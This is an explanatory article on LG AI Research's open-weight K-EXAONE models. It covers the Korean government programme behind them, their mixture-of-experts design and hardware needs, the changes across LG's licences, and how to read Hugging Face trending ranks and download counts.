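# K-EXAONE's open-weight release on Hugging Face and its international reception

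## What LG released and what it takes to run it

K-EXAONE is a South Korean large language model that LG AI Research, the LG Group's AI laboratory, built under a government programme. The laboratory released it around the turn of 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models. The model has 236 billion parameters, the numerical values it learns in training and uses to predict the next piece of a text. On 11 January 2026, LG announced that K-EXAONE had reached second place on Hugging Face's list of trending models and that Epoch AI, a US nonprofit, had added it to a database of notable AI models. LG AI Research released a successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters, on 31 July 2026. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) reports that K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of 2.0, followed in November.

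### The laboratory and the government project

LG Group launched LG AI Research in December 2020. A year later the lab had its first EXAONE (short for "Expert AI for Everyone"), a 300-billion-parameter model for text and images, according to the company history in its *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026). Before K-EXAONE, the models LG opened for download were much smaller. The first was a lightweight version of EXAONE 3.0, which LG offered for research use in August 2024 (LG, *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개*, 2024). It had 7.8 billion parameters, and the largest of the EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE 4.0 models on LG AI Research's Hugging Face page have 32 billion. Hugging Face's *EXAONE 4* (2025) dates EXAONE 4.0 to July 2025, so LG moved from that model to K-EXAONE, which is more than seven times the size, within half a year.

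LG attributes the jump mostly to hardware. According to LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, South Korea lacked dedicated AI data centres and high-performance chips, so its developers had concentrated on small models, and the government then provided chips, data and help with hiring.

The programme is the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project (English-language reports also call it "independent" or "proprietary"), which the Ministry of Science and ICT runs as a knockout competition. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. In August 2025 the ministry picked five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to share 200 billion won of support (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT,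 LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* reports that the ministry would buy 10 billion won of data for all the teams jointly and give each another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. LG, Upstage and NC AI would also get the use of either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. LG's partners included FuriosaAI, a chip designer, and FriendliAI, which hosts models for customers online.

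The ministry wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global ones, and planned to eliminate teams every six months until two remained in 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reported that LG promised over 100% and said it would release its model as open source. The ministry had given the teams high marks for letting other companies use their models commercially. So the public release was part of LG's bid from the start, and doesn't seem to have been purely a gesture to developers abroad.

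Support grew as the project went on. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined late, was to have 768 B200 GPUs, on a par with the existing teams, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI" (Comprehensive)*. Motif was eliminated in August 2026, leaving LG, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). LG aims to finish its third-round model by January 2027.

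### What was on the Hugging Face page

K-EXAONE is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run them on their own machines. The developer of such a model can still keep the training data and code private, and the licence may rule out many uses. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compares the four models in the second round of the Korean project. All four teams had posted weights on Hugging Face, but SK Telecom allowed any commercial use, while Motif required written permission for it. LG issued the first K-EXAONE under its own licence. Korean press reports often call such models "open source", although in the strict sense that term requires a good deal more than published weights.

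Besides the weights, the page holds a model card, the standard description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face. The card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-236B-A23B*, gives the network's dimensions, test scores, sample code, recommended settings and known limitations, and links to the licence and a technical report. The 29-page *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the model. They pretrained it in three stages at 8-bit precision, then extended the length of text it can handle in two steps. They finished with supervised examples, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and training on preferences between responses.

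Some of LG's descriptions are specific enough for an outside group to implement, including that of its reinforcement-learning method, AGAPO. When all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, AGAPO keeps those attempts and gives them a small penalty, whereas the common alternative discards the problem.

Nobody outside LG could repeat the whole training run because LG did not publish the data. LG AI Research has a handful of public datasets on Hugging Face, but the K-EXAONE training corpus is not among them. LG says it screened all of the data for copyright problems and used only about half of what it had available, but outsiders cannot verify either claim.

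The standard tools did not yet support K-EXAONE's architecture, so LG published modified copies of the software needed to run it: Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, and three inference engines (programs that run a downloaded model), vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The model card includes no training scripts. Nvidia later released tools for training the weights further. NVIDIA's *EXAONE* documents conversion support and ready-made H100 configurations for K-EXAONE in Megatron Bridge, the company's own software.

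### December or January?

Sources disagree about the release date, mainly because LG presented the model several times. It first showed K-EXAONE on 30 December 2025, at a government event in the COEX convention centre in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's account, *LG AI Research Institute Unveils "K-ExaOne," Surpassing US and China Open-Source AI*, focuses on performance and does not mention a download.

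LLM Stats' *K-EXAONE-236B-A23B* gives the most exact release date, 31 December 2025, but the date is somewhat doubtful. The listing cites no source for it, and its own timeline gives the release as "Unknown". The listing also mistakes "A23B", which stands for 23 billion active parameters, for a compression format, and gives October 2025 as the training data cutoff, while LG's model card gives December 2024. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* and LLM Reference's *K-EXAONE Models by LG Research* also date the release to December 2025, without giving a day. The model card has no upload date. Its suggested citation dates the technical report to 2025, which would fit a card drafted in December but is weak evidence.

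The January dates are firmer. LG submitted the technical report on 5 January 2026 and revised it on 9 January. The Asia Business Daily dates the announcement about test scores and the trending list to 11 January, and The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* treats the weights as already released by then. A day later, LG's English-language press release said the company "today announced the public release" of the model. But the same text says K-EXAONE climbed the trending list after its release on Hugging Face, so the upload must have come before the announcement.

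The "January release" refers to LG's publicity on 11 and 12 January. The weights were public by 11 January at the latest, and probably from the last days of December.

### How the model works

K-EXAONE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a large part of each layer consists of small sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), a router selects the eight highest-scoring experts out of 128, and a ninth, shared expert is always used. The model therefore uses only about 23 billion of its 236 billion parameters at a time, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

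Nearly all of the model's parameters appear to be in its experts, based on the dimensions on the model card. Each expert takes in 6,144 numbers and works with 2,048 internally. If it has the three weight matrices usual in this kind of design, it has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048, or about 38 million, parameters. The 128 experts in each of 48 layers would then total roughly 230 billion. The nine experts per layer that are active for each token account for about 16 billion, and most of the remaining active parameters are in parts that every token uses.

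This arrangement reduces computation but not storage, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token, so all of them must be available.

K-EXAONE's design also reduces the memory needed for long texts. The model can take in 262,144 tokens at once, which LG equates to more than 400 A4 pages. Through a mechanism called attention, each token draws on the ones before it, so the engine has to keep a record of those earlier tokens in memory. In three of every four layers, attention covers only the last 128 tokens; in the fourth, it covers the entire text. At 16-bit precision, the record takes 4,096 bytes per token per layer, so a text of maximum length needs about 13 GB across the 12 full-range layers. It would need about 52 GB if all 48 layers covered the entire text.

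Two further features make the model faster. Its vocabulary of 153,600 tokens includes common word pairs such as "New York" as single units, and LG puts the gain at about 30% more text per token than in earlier EXAONE models. An extra module also predicts one token further ahead, which raises output speed to about 1.5 times. (In the press release this appears as a boost of 150%, which would mean two and a half times; the model card's figure is the more believable.)

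The model supports Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese. It has two modes. In reasoning mode, the default, it writes out intermediate steps before answering. LG recommends this mode when accuracy matters. Non-reasoning mode skips the steps and responds sooner.

### Who could run it

Memory is the first obstacle to running K-EXAONE. Its 236 billion parameters fill about 472 GB in the usual format, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. Quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision, need less memory but usually lose some quality. The table shows the smallest number of Nvidia data-centre chips that can hold the weights alone.

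| Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | H200 chips (141 GB each) | A100 chips (80 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 472 GB | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 236 GB | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 118 GB | 1 | 2 |

LG's model card gives a setup for running the model at its full context length on four H200 GPUs, with either vLLM or SGLang. The four GPUs have about 564 GB of memory in total. Loading the weights at 2 bytes per parameter leaves about 92 GB for everything else, enough to process at most six or seven texts of maximum length at once, or many more short ones.

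LG's public statements suggest that more modest hardware is enough. An LG official told The Korea Times that the model delivers frontier-level performance "even on A100-class graphics processing units", without "ultra-expensive infrastructure", and the press release recommends it to companies with limited means. The A100 dates from 2020 and is a generation older than the H200. The claim is plausible as far as the type of chip goes, but LG did not say how many A100s the model needs, which determines who can afford to run it.

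At 2 bytes per parameter, six A100s would barely hold the weights. In practice, eight are more likely to be needed, because engines usually divide a model's attention heads equally among the chips, and K-EXAONE's 64 do not divide by six. Eight A100s make up one standard server, with 640 GB of memory. At 1 byte, three chips would have only 4 GB to spare in total, so four is the realistic minimum. The A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so an engine using that format has to expand the weights as it calculates, which keeps the memory saving but loses much of the speed gain. An earlier version of the A100 has only 40 GB, and holding the weights at 2 bytes would take twelve of those.

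A company or university department with a full A100 server could run K-EXAONE, as could anyone prepared to rent one. More users can therefore run it than could run a model that needs the newest chips, which probably matters in South Korea, where LG says such chips were scarce. Gaming cards have at most 24 or 32 GB of memory, too little for even the half-byte copy, which needs 118 GB. An enthusiast whose workstation has well over 118 GB of ordinary memory can run a heavily quantised copy with LG's version of llama.cpp. It runs slowly, though the small number of active parameters helps.

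LG's earlier models need far less memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, EXAONE 4.0's 32 billion parameters take 64 GB and fit on a single 80 GB A100. The 7.8-billion-parameter models need about 16 GB, which a good gaming card can hold. Most people who had tried those models at home could use K-EXAONE only on someone else's servers, such as through the FriendliAI service that LG made free until 28 January.

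## What the licence allows

A model's licence sets out what the developer allows users to do with the downloaded weights. Since August 2024 LG has used five licences for its downloadable models: three versions of a non-commercial licence for the EXAONE series, a separate agreement for K-EXAONE, and Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, for K-EXAONE 2.0.

### The non-commercial licences

LG released EXAONE 3.0 on 7 August 2024 and revised its licence the next day. The original licence was apparently the *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.0* from LG Management Development Institute, the LG company that owns the EXAONE models. It limited users to "internal research purposes". They could test the model, modify it and use it in non-commercial competitions, but could not share the original or a modified copy, or run it as a service for others, even free of charge. Researchers could publish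 their findings, but only with as much of the model's output as the findings required.

LG AI Research's *EXAONE 3.0* (2024) names version 1.1 as the model's licence. In its change log, LG said the revision of 8 August was for "revitalizing the research ecosystem". The main change in LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1* was to let users share the model and their modified copies, provided they included the licence text and began the name of any modified model with "EXAONE". A sentence left over from version 1.0 still lists "external distribution" among the forbidden uses, but the new permission is more specific and would presumably prevail.

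Version 1.2 of the licence came with EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) lists three changes: LG dropped its claim to own the model's outputs, allowed educational use alongside research, and restricted the use of the model to develop competitors to EXAONE. The third change relaxed the earlier terms. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 had banned the use of the model or its outputs to develop or improve any other model, while LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* bans this only for models that compete with LG's.

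The change to the rules on outputs is also limited. Under the first two versions of the licence, LG owned everything the model generated, and a user who lost the licence had to destroy those outputs along with the weights. Version 1.2 removed both rules but kept the ban on commercial use of outputs. For example, if a researcher uses EXAONE 4.0 to write a program, LG does not claim to own the program, but the researcher has still agreed not to sell it.

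Several other terms stayed the same throughout:

- Users may not earn revenue from the model, directly or indirectly, without a separate agreement.
- LG owns every modified version, whoever made it.
- LG can end the licence at any time, with or without cause. The user must then delete all copies and certify in writing that they have done so.
- LG can change the terms by posting new ones, and anyone who goes on using the model accepts them.
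- Users must cover LG's legal costs if their use of the model leads to a claim against it.
- Korean law applies, and a single arbitrator in Seoul settles disputes, in English.

All three versions also forbid attempts to work out the model's "underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure", except where the law expressly permits them. This is a strange rule for a research licence, because interpretability researchers do more or less this when they examine a network's internals to learn how it produces its answers. The agreements also allow experiments and analyses that explore the model's capabilities, so LG probably didn't mean to exclude such work, but a cautious university lawyer could reasonably hesitate to approve it.

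The terms drew criticism early on. Maginative's *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* reports strong test results for the model but describes its licence as one that "severely constrains its use", in contrast to that of Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta's terms also set a limit for services with 700 million or more monthly users, as 권 (2026) notes in *글로벌 AI 경쟁력 확보를 위한 오픈소스AI 활성화 방안*, but almost no start-up would come near it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything. LG was relaxing its terms during this period, but its competitors had started from much more permissive ones.

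### The K-EXAONE licence

LG AI Research's model card for the first K-EXAONE links to the licence, the "K-EXAONE AI Model License Agreement", without summarising its terms. Unlike the full names of the three EXAONE licences, this name does not end in "NC", for non-commercial. Artificial Analysis states that the licence allows commercial use.

Artificial Analysis's statement that the first K-EXAONE's licence permits commercial use fits the ministry's selection criteria and LG's pitch to smaller companies. Korean coverage of the next model might suggest that the first was for research only, because 권 and 서 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*, wrote that LG's move to Apache 2.0 made commercial as well as research use possible. Artificial Analysis is the better guide because it describes the K-EXAONE licence itself, whereas 권 and 서 were describing Apache 2.0.

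The old licence's permission probably came with conditions. 서 writes that companies no longer had to follow LG's separate terms of use after the switch to Apache 2.0, and LG AI Research describes the new licence as allowing commercial use "without restrictions". Neither specifies what the old conditions were.

That leaves most of the important questions about the K-EXAONE licence open:

- Can LG revoke it without cause?
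- Does LG claim the outputs, or any rights in modified versions?
- Must a modified model carry the K-EXAONE name?
- May users train competing models on the outputs?
- Which country's law applies?

LG wrote a separate agreement for K-EXAONE, so version 1.2 of the EXAONE licence is an unreliable guide to what K-EXAONE's licence allows. A company planning a product on K-EXAONE should check the termination clause first, because permission to sell the product is worth much less if LG can withdraw it at will.

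The model card also has a rule against users engaging in malicious activities that could lead the model to produce outputs contrary to LG's ethical principles. It is also unclear whether the licence gives this rule any legal force.

### K-EXAONE 2.0 and Apache 2.0

LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. LG AI Research stated in *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* that it aimed to let the wider AI community "inspect, deploy, and build upon" the model.

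Apache 2.0 gives every recipient a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free right to copy, modify, distribute and sublicense the work, including for commercial purposes. The copyright grant is irrevocable, so LG could release a later model on stricter terms but could not withdraw this one from people who comply with its licence. A separate grant covers any patents held by contributors that their contributions to the work would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement, claiming that the work infringes the user's patents, loses this grant.

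Most of the conditions apply to people who redistribute the model. They must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they have changed. They can license their own changes under different terms, including proprietary ones. The licence doesn't let them use LG's trademarks except to say where the model came from, and LG provides no warranty. Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit specific uses and gives LG no rights to the model's output.

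The model card for 2.0 still includes the earlier notice about malicious activities. The notice appears under the model's limitations, not its licence, and Apache 2.0 has no matching condition. LG would probably struggle to enforce it as a licence term, although laws such as those against fraud and harassment still apply to users.

According to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] LG, 더 크게 진화한 'K-엑사원'…확산 속도전*, LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by reusing the first model's weights and expanding the network from 48 layers to 78 and from 128 experts per layer to 256, which took fewer resources than training from scratch. As the owner of both models, LG was free to put 2.0 under new terms. Its announcement concerns 2.0, so the first model presumably keeps its original licence.

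A user who wants the clearer Apache licence therefore has to run the bigger model, K-EXAONE 2.0. LG's instructions for 2.0 use 16 H200 GPUs, compared with four for the first K-EXAONE. For a small company, the clearer licence may not be worth four times the hardware, especially if the K-EXAONE agreement turns out to be permissive enough. The Apache licence for 2.0 also does not automatically cover K-EXAONE 2.5, which 황 describes as a free online service without mentioning a download.

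LG was catching up within the government project. SK Telecom had used Apache 2.0 since its first-round model, A.X K1, as 서 points out. Upstage's "Solar licence", based on Apache 2.0, permits commercial use but requires derived models' names to begin with "Solar" and related screens and documents to display "Built with Solar". LG's EXAONE licences had a similar naming rule, which LG dropped for 2.0.

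### Why EXAONE 4.5 is different

EXAONE 4.5, a model for images and text that LG released in April 2026, carries the non-commercial EXAONE licence instead of Apache 2.0. LG does not appear to have explained why.

A simple rule of the government project is unlikely to be the reason. Motif was in the second round despite its restrictive licence, so free commercial use can't have been a condition of taking part. More plausibly, the ministry's preference for commercial openness gave LG an incentive with K-EXAONE, its entry in the competition, that it didn't have with EXAONE 4.5. LG may also prefer to sell licences for EXAONE 4.5. These are guesses, and both could be true.

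Large public services use EXAONE 4.5 despite its non-commercial terms. 이 reports that South Korea's interior ministry uses it to analyse more than 39,000 safety hazard reports from the public each day. The food and drug safety ministry uses it in reviewing new medicines. The licence on the downloadable weights limits what the public may do with them, but LG, as the owner, can grant other rights to anyone.

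### Three test cases

The table compares how each licence works in practice for a start-up that sells a chatbot, a university that publishes a fine-tuned model (one it has trained further on its own data), and a company that trains a rival model on the licensed model's outputs.

| Licence | Start-up sells a chatbot | University publishes a fine-tuned model | Company trains a rival on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
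| EXAONE 1.0 | No | No | No |
| EXAONE 1.1 | No | Yes, for research | No |
| EXAONE 1.2 | No | Yes, for research and education | No |
| K-EXAONE | Yes, according to Artificial Analysis; conditions unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apache 2.0 (K-EXAONE 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The start-up could not get round the EXAONE licences by giving the chatbot away and selling advertising, because the ban covers indirect revenue too. It would need its own agreement with LG or a supplier that had one. Nota AI, for example, has an agreement with LG that lets it build EXAONE into its products for transport and industrial safety. LG AI Research's *EXAONE-4.0-32B* directs EXAONE 4.0 users to FriendliAI as a commercially licensed service. The start-up can probably go ahead with the first K-EXAONE, subject to any conditions in the agreement. With 2.0, its main problem is likely to be the cost of the hardware.

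Under version 1.0, the university could have published a paper about its fine-tuned model but not the model itself. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 allow it to publish the weights under a name beginning with "EXAONE". The same limits apply to everyone who downloads them, so a company could not put the model in a product. The university would not own the model either, even though it had supplied the data and paid for the training. If LG ended the licence, the university would have to delete its copies, which is a risk for a project meant to last several years. Under Apache 2.0, the university keeps the rights in its own changes, can choose the model's name, and only has to include the required notices.

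Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the licence banned distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) for any purpose. Even a spam filter trained on EXAONE-generated examples would have broken the rule. Under version 1.2, a research group could train that filter, but not a model that competes with EXAONE. The agreement doesn't define "compete", and LG builds both text and image models, so a careful reader would interpret the word broadly.

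Enforcing the ban on distillation would be difficult. LG would have to show that the training text came from EXAONE. A contract also generally binds only the people who accepted it, so a company that collected EXAONE-written text from public websites may never have agreed to the licence. Apache 2.0 has no such ban, and a company that runs an Apache-licensed model on its own machines can train any model it likes on the output. If it uses the model through an online service, the provider's terms also apply, and those may well restrict distillation.

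### Open weights and open source AI

LG has used the term "open source" loosely. In August 2024 it announced EXAONE 3.0 as open source in the same text that limited the model to research. A later account of the release, LG AI Research's *The honor of receiving Presidential Citation! Leading software innovation with EXAONE*, uses the accurate term, "open weight". It also says the release gave start-ups a chance to use the latest generative AI. Start-ups could experiment with the model, but they needed a separate agreement for any product.

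The stricter term has had a formal meaning since October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published one for AI. It did so to resolve confusion about what the term covered, according to 권, in *오픈소스AI 개념 및 글로벌 오픈소스 모델 동향*. The definition has two parts. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must also provide what a skilled person needs to make meaningful changes:

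- the model's parameters;
- the complete code for training and running it;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for someone to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer does not have to publish all of the data itself. In 권's summary of the OSI's categories, a release that offers only the parameters is "open weights", a separate category from open source models and open source systems.

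Every model under the non-commercial licences, including EXAONE 4.5, fails the first part of the definition because a ban on commercial use is incompatible with use for any purpose. Version 1.0 also did not allow sharing. The missing materials would be a problem even without the ban. For EXAONE 4.0.1, the European Open Source AI Index found public weights but no pretraining or fine-tuning data, and a code repository with no training code.

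The first K-EXAONE also fails, whatever its licence permits, because its training code is not public.

K-EXAONE 2.0 comes closest to meeting the OSI's definition of open source AI. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is OSI-approved and grants all four freedoms for the weights. The model card offers the weights, software for running them and a technical report. A very thorough report might meet the requirement for information about the data, but the training code is missing. K-EXAONE 2.0 is therefore an open-weight model under an open source licence, not open source AI by that definition.

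The OSI's test is all or nothing, and LG fares better under a graded one. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three levels, which 권 lists as open science model, open tooling model and open model. K-EXAONE 2.0 is a plausible candidate for the last, which is the least demanding. The middle level also requires the training code, and the top level requires the data.

The shortfall matters more to some users than to others. The start-up with the chatbot can run, adapt and sell K-EXAONE 2.0 without seeing the training data. A researcher would need that data to check LG's claim that it screened the data for copyright problems, or to find out whether test questions had leaked into the training set, and the Apache licence does not provide it. South Korean developers seem to care about this. In 권's survey of 371 of them, the items they chose as most important for an open source AI developer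 to publish were the model, information about the data, the training data itself and technical documentation. Of these, LG has published the model and the documentation for K-EXAONE 2.0.

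## Trending rank and downloads on Hugging Face

LG's main evidence that developers abroad were interested in K-EXAONE was its place on Hugging Face's trending list. Hugging Face also counts each model's likes and downloads. K-EXAONE did well on likes, at least by LG's standards, but much less well on downloads.

### The second-place claim

The claim that K-EXAONE ranked second on Hugging Face's trending list comes from LG. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* covers LG's announcement of 11 January 2026 and puts the model in second place "immediately after its release". The Korea Times reported the same rank, and LG AI Research repeated it in its English press release a day later. All three use nearly the same wording, so the newspaper reports don't independently confirm the rank.

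None of the three says when K-EXAONE reached second place, how long it stayed there, or which model was first. Nobody outside LG seems to have published a dated copy of the list with K-EXAONE on it. PromptLayer's *K-EXAONE-236B-A23B*, a software company's page that repeats data from Hugging Face, gives 26 December 2025 as the day LG created the model's repository (its page and file store). The model can't have trended before then, so it must have reached second place in the 16 days before LG's announcement. The release may have come after 26 December, because developers can create a repository privately and open it later.

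*Trending repositories on Hugging Face*, a dataset created by Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face, may provide a better record of K-EXAONE's rank. Every day, a script adds the top 20 models, with each model's rank, likes in the last week, total likes and downloads in the last month. If the script was still running in early January 2026, the dataset would show when K-EXAONE was second and which model was ahead of it.

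LG's claim is plausible even without that record. K-EXAONE had 563 likes by mid-May 2026, according to PromptLayer, about twice as many as EXAONE 4.0 32B had by July. Soon afterwards, in February, three Korean models trended at the same time, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, the platform's spring 2026 report, though its text doesn't name them (Hugging Face, 2026).

K-EXAONE's second-place rank is weak evidence of the "strong international interest" that LG's press release says it shows. The ranking is "global" only in that it covers models from everywhere. It doesn't show where the people who liked a model live, and many of K-EXAONE's likes could have come from Korea, where the press closely followed the national competition it was entered in.

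### How a model gets onto the list

The trending list reflects the likes that users gave in the last week, according to Lesage's description of the dataset. Any registered user can like a model once by clicking a button beside its name, even without having downloaded or run it. Hugging Face treats likes as a sign of attention, partly because people use them to find a model again later, and cautions that they do not always reflect usage.

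Lesage's description is an older one, and Hugging Face may have changed the formula since. In *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user asked whether recent downloads or updates also matter. The only reply was that the criteria were probably not public. Recent likes are the only documented factor, but there may be others.

A model can trend with few downloads if the trending list ranks models by likes in the last week. Suppose a small document-search model from 2022 is built into many companies' software, which downloads it 5 million times a month. Few people have any reason to visit its page, and it gets 20 likes this week. Suppose also that a very large model came out on Monday. News coverage brings thousands of people to its page and 300 of them like it, but only 40 have the hardware to run it and download it. The new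 model would rank far above the old one, which has more than 100,000 times as many downloads.

Real models show the same gap between downloads and likes. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a later Hugging Face report covering January to August 2026, gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search. Users and their software downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it had only 5,156 likes. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, attributes the difference to timing, with likes coming mostly around big launches and downloads building up for older, stable models that companies already use in their products.

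K-EXAONE reached second place with at most about 563 likes, its total in mid-May, unless many users had withdrawn theirs by then. By comparison, *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counts 11,200 likes across 15 notable models released between mid-June and mid-July 2026, an average of roughly 750 each within a month. A few very popular models may have raised that average, but K-EXAONE probably still benefited from weak competition, since few developers release major models over the New Year holiday.

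Lesage also warns that some users might be tempted to generate fake likes. There is no sign that anyone did so for K-EXAONE. Korean developers and LG's own staff could easily have supplied a few hundred genuine likes.

### What counts as a download

The "downloads last month" figure on a model's page covers the previous 30 days, so it can fall. In another forum thread, *Model download statistics*, a researcher asked why the count for one of OpenAI's speech models had dropped overnight, and the answer quoted this definition. Hugging Face keeps the all-time total separately.

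Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform measures downloads by counting requests for one or a few "query files" per model. Counting every file would inflate the total, because a large model consists of many files. The default query file is config.json, a small settings file that software reads before it loads the weights. Each request for it counts as one download, including HEAD requests, in which a program asks only for information about the file, for example to check whether its saved copy is current.

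Hugging Face's download figures count requests, and its *Publisher Analytics* states that they are not deduplicated by user. If a developer restarts a server holding K-EXAONE 20 times a day for testing, and the software checks for a newer version each time, that developer would add 600 "downloads" in 30 days without fetching the weights again. But a company that downloads the model once and copies it to a hundred of its own machines may add only one.

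The rules for counting downloads also vary by file type. For GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, each file counts separately, so copying a whole repository with five GGUF files adds five downloads.

In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Hugging Face staff member yjernite lists several other things that affect download counts, including saved copies, virtual machines that change their network address, VPNs, and the removal of downloads that the platform identifies as spam. yjernite advises researchers to treat the counts as noisy data.

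LG may know more about K-EXAONE's downloads than the public does. Hugging Face sells its largest customers an add-on with request-level logs, which they can use to estimate the number of unique downloaders. LG does not appear to have published such an estimate for K-EXAONE.

### The figures

The monthly counts below come from LG AI Research's model pages and collections, including *EXAONE 4.5* and *K-EXAONE-2.0*. The likes for the first K-EXAONE come from PromptLayer. The last row shows GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai that is almost exactly the same size as K-EXAONE 2.0. Its figures come from *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a collection of popular models and papers on Hugging Face.

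| Model | Parameters | Downloads in the previous 30 days | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 7.8 billion | 228,000 (late July 2026) | 158 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 32 billion | 679 (late July 2026) | 301 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 29,900 (late July 2026) | 281 |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B | 33 billion | 279,000 (late July 2026) | 177 |
| K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 8,506 (mid-March 2026) | 563 (mid-May) |
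| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 3,334 (late August 2026) | 136 (mid-August) |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 2,770,000 (August 2026) | 5,020 |

K-EXAONE has the most likes of LG's models in the table, but EXAONE 3.5 7.8B had about 27 times as many monthly downloads. The mismatch between likes and downloads is even clearer for EXAONE Deep 32B, which has the second-most likes of the LG models and the fewest downloads.

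The download counts come from different months, which matters because they change a lot. In April 2026, LG AI Research's *EXAONE-3.5* (2025) collection listed 383,000 monthly downloads for the 7.8-billion-parameter model. By late July, the model's monthly downloads had fallen by 40%, while its likes had risen from 147 to 158.

K-EXAONE's March figure also excludes its launch, because it covers the 30 days before mid-March, which began roughly six or seven weeks after release. Hugging Face reports that engagement with open models tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a count from January would probably have been higher.

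The only later download figure for the first K-EXAONE comes from PromptLayer, which listed 52,000 in mid-May and described it as the total since release. That would average about 11,500 a month, which fits well with 8,506 in a quiet month and more at launch. But Hugging Face's standard data feed supplies the 30-day count by default, and a site that copies the feed could easily mislabel it. If 52,000 is a 30-day count, monthly downloads had grown sixfold in two months. A total since release seems somewhat more likely, because nothing obvious happened in April or May to cause such a jump.

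#### EXAONE 4.0's half a million

The Korean press cited much higher download counts for LG's earlier models. The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 passed 500,000 downloads within two weeks of its release on 15 July 2025 and reached 550,000 by the end of the month. That is about 37,000 downloads a day, compared with about 1,000 a day a year later.

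Part of this fall is the normal decline after a launch, but the 550,000 downloads are also unlikely to represent 550,000 people. A year later, the model had 281 likes, or about one for every 2,000 of those early downloads. Automated systems that repeatedly request the model would explain the imbalance, although neither LG nor Hugging Face has said what caused it.

#### K-EXAONE 2.0 and its compressed copies

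Early downloads are easier to judge fairly for K-EXAONE 2.0 because its release date, 31 July 2026, is certain. About two weeks later, the main version had 1,610 downloads. LG's two quantised versions, one 8-bit and one mostly 4-bit, had 1,280 and 916, and a fourth version, with an extra module that speeds up output, had 702. Together, the four had about 4,500 downloads, compared with half a million for EXAONE 4.0 over a similar period.

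The main version accounts for only 36% of that total, so counting only its downloads understates interest in the model. If the proportions stayed the same, the 3,334 downloads shown on LG AI Research's page in late August would correspond to about 9,300 across all four versions. Some of these would come from the same people trying more than one version.

### Why the comparisons are rough

The most obvious reason for K-EXAONE's low download count is its size, because few people have the hardware to run it. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

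But small models are also far more numerous. Hugging Face cites an analysis by the ATOM Project, which tracks the use of open models, that accounts for this by comparing only the top ten models in each size class. Among these, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion. EXAONE 3.5 7.8B's lead over K-EXAONE is much larger, so size is probably only part of the explanation, though the two measures are not quite the same.

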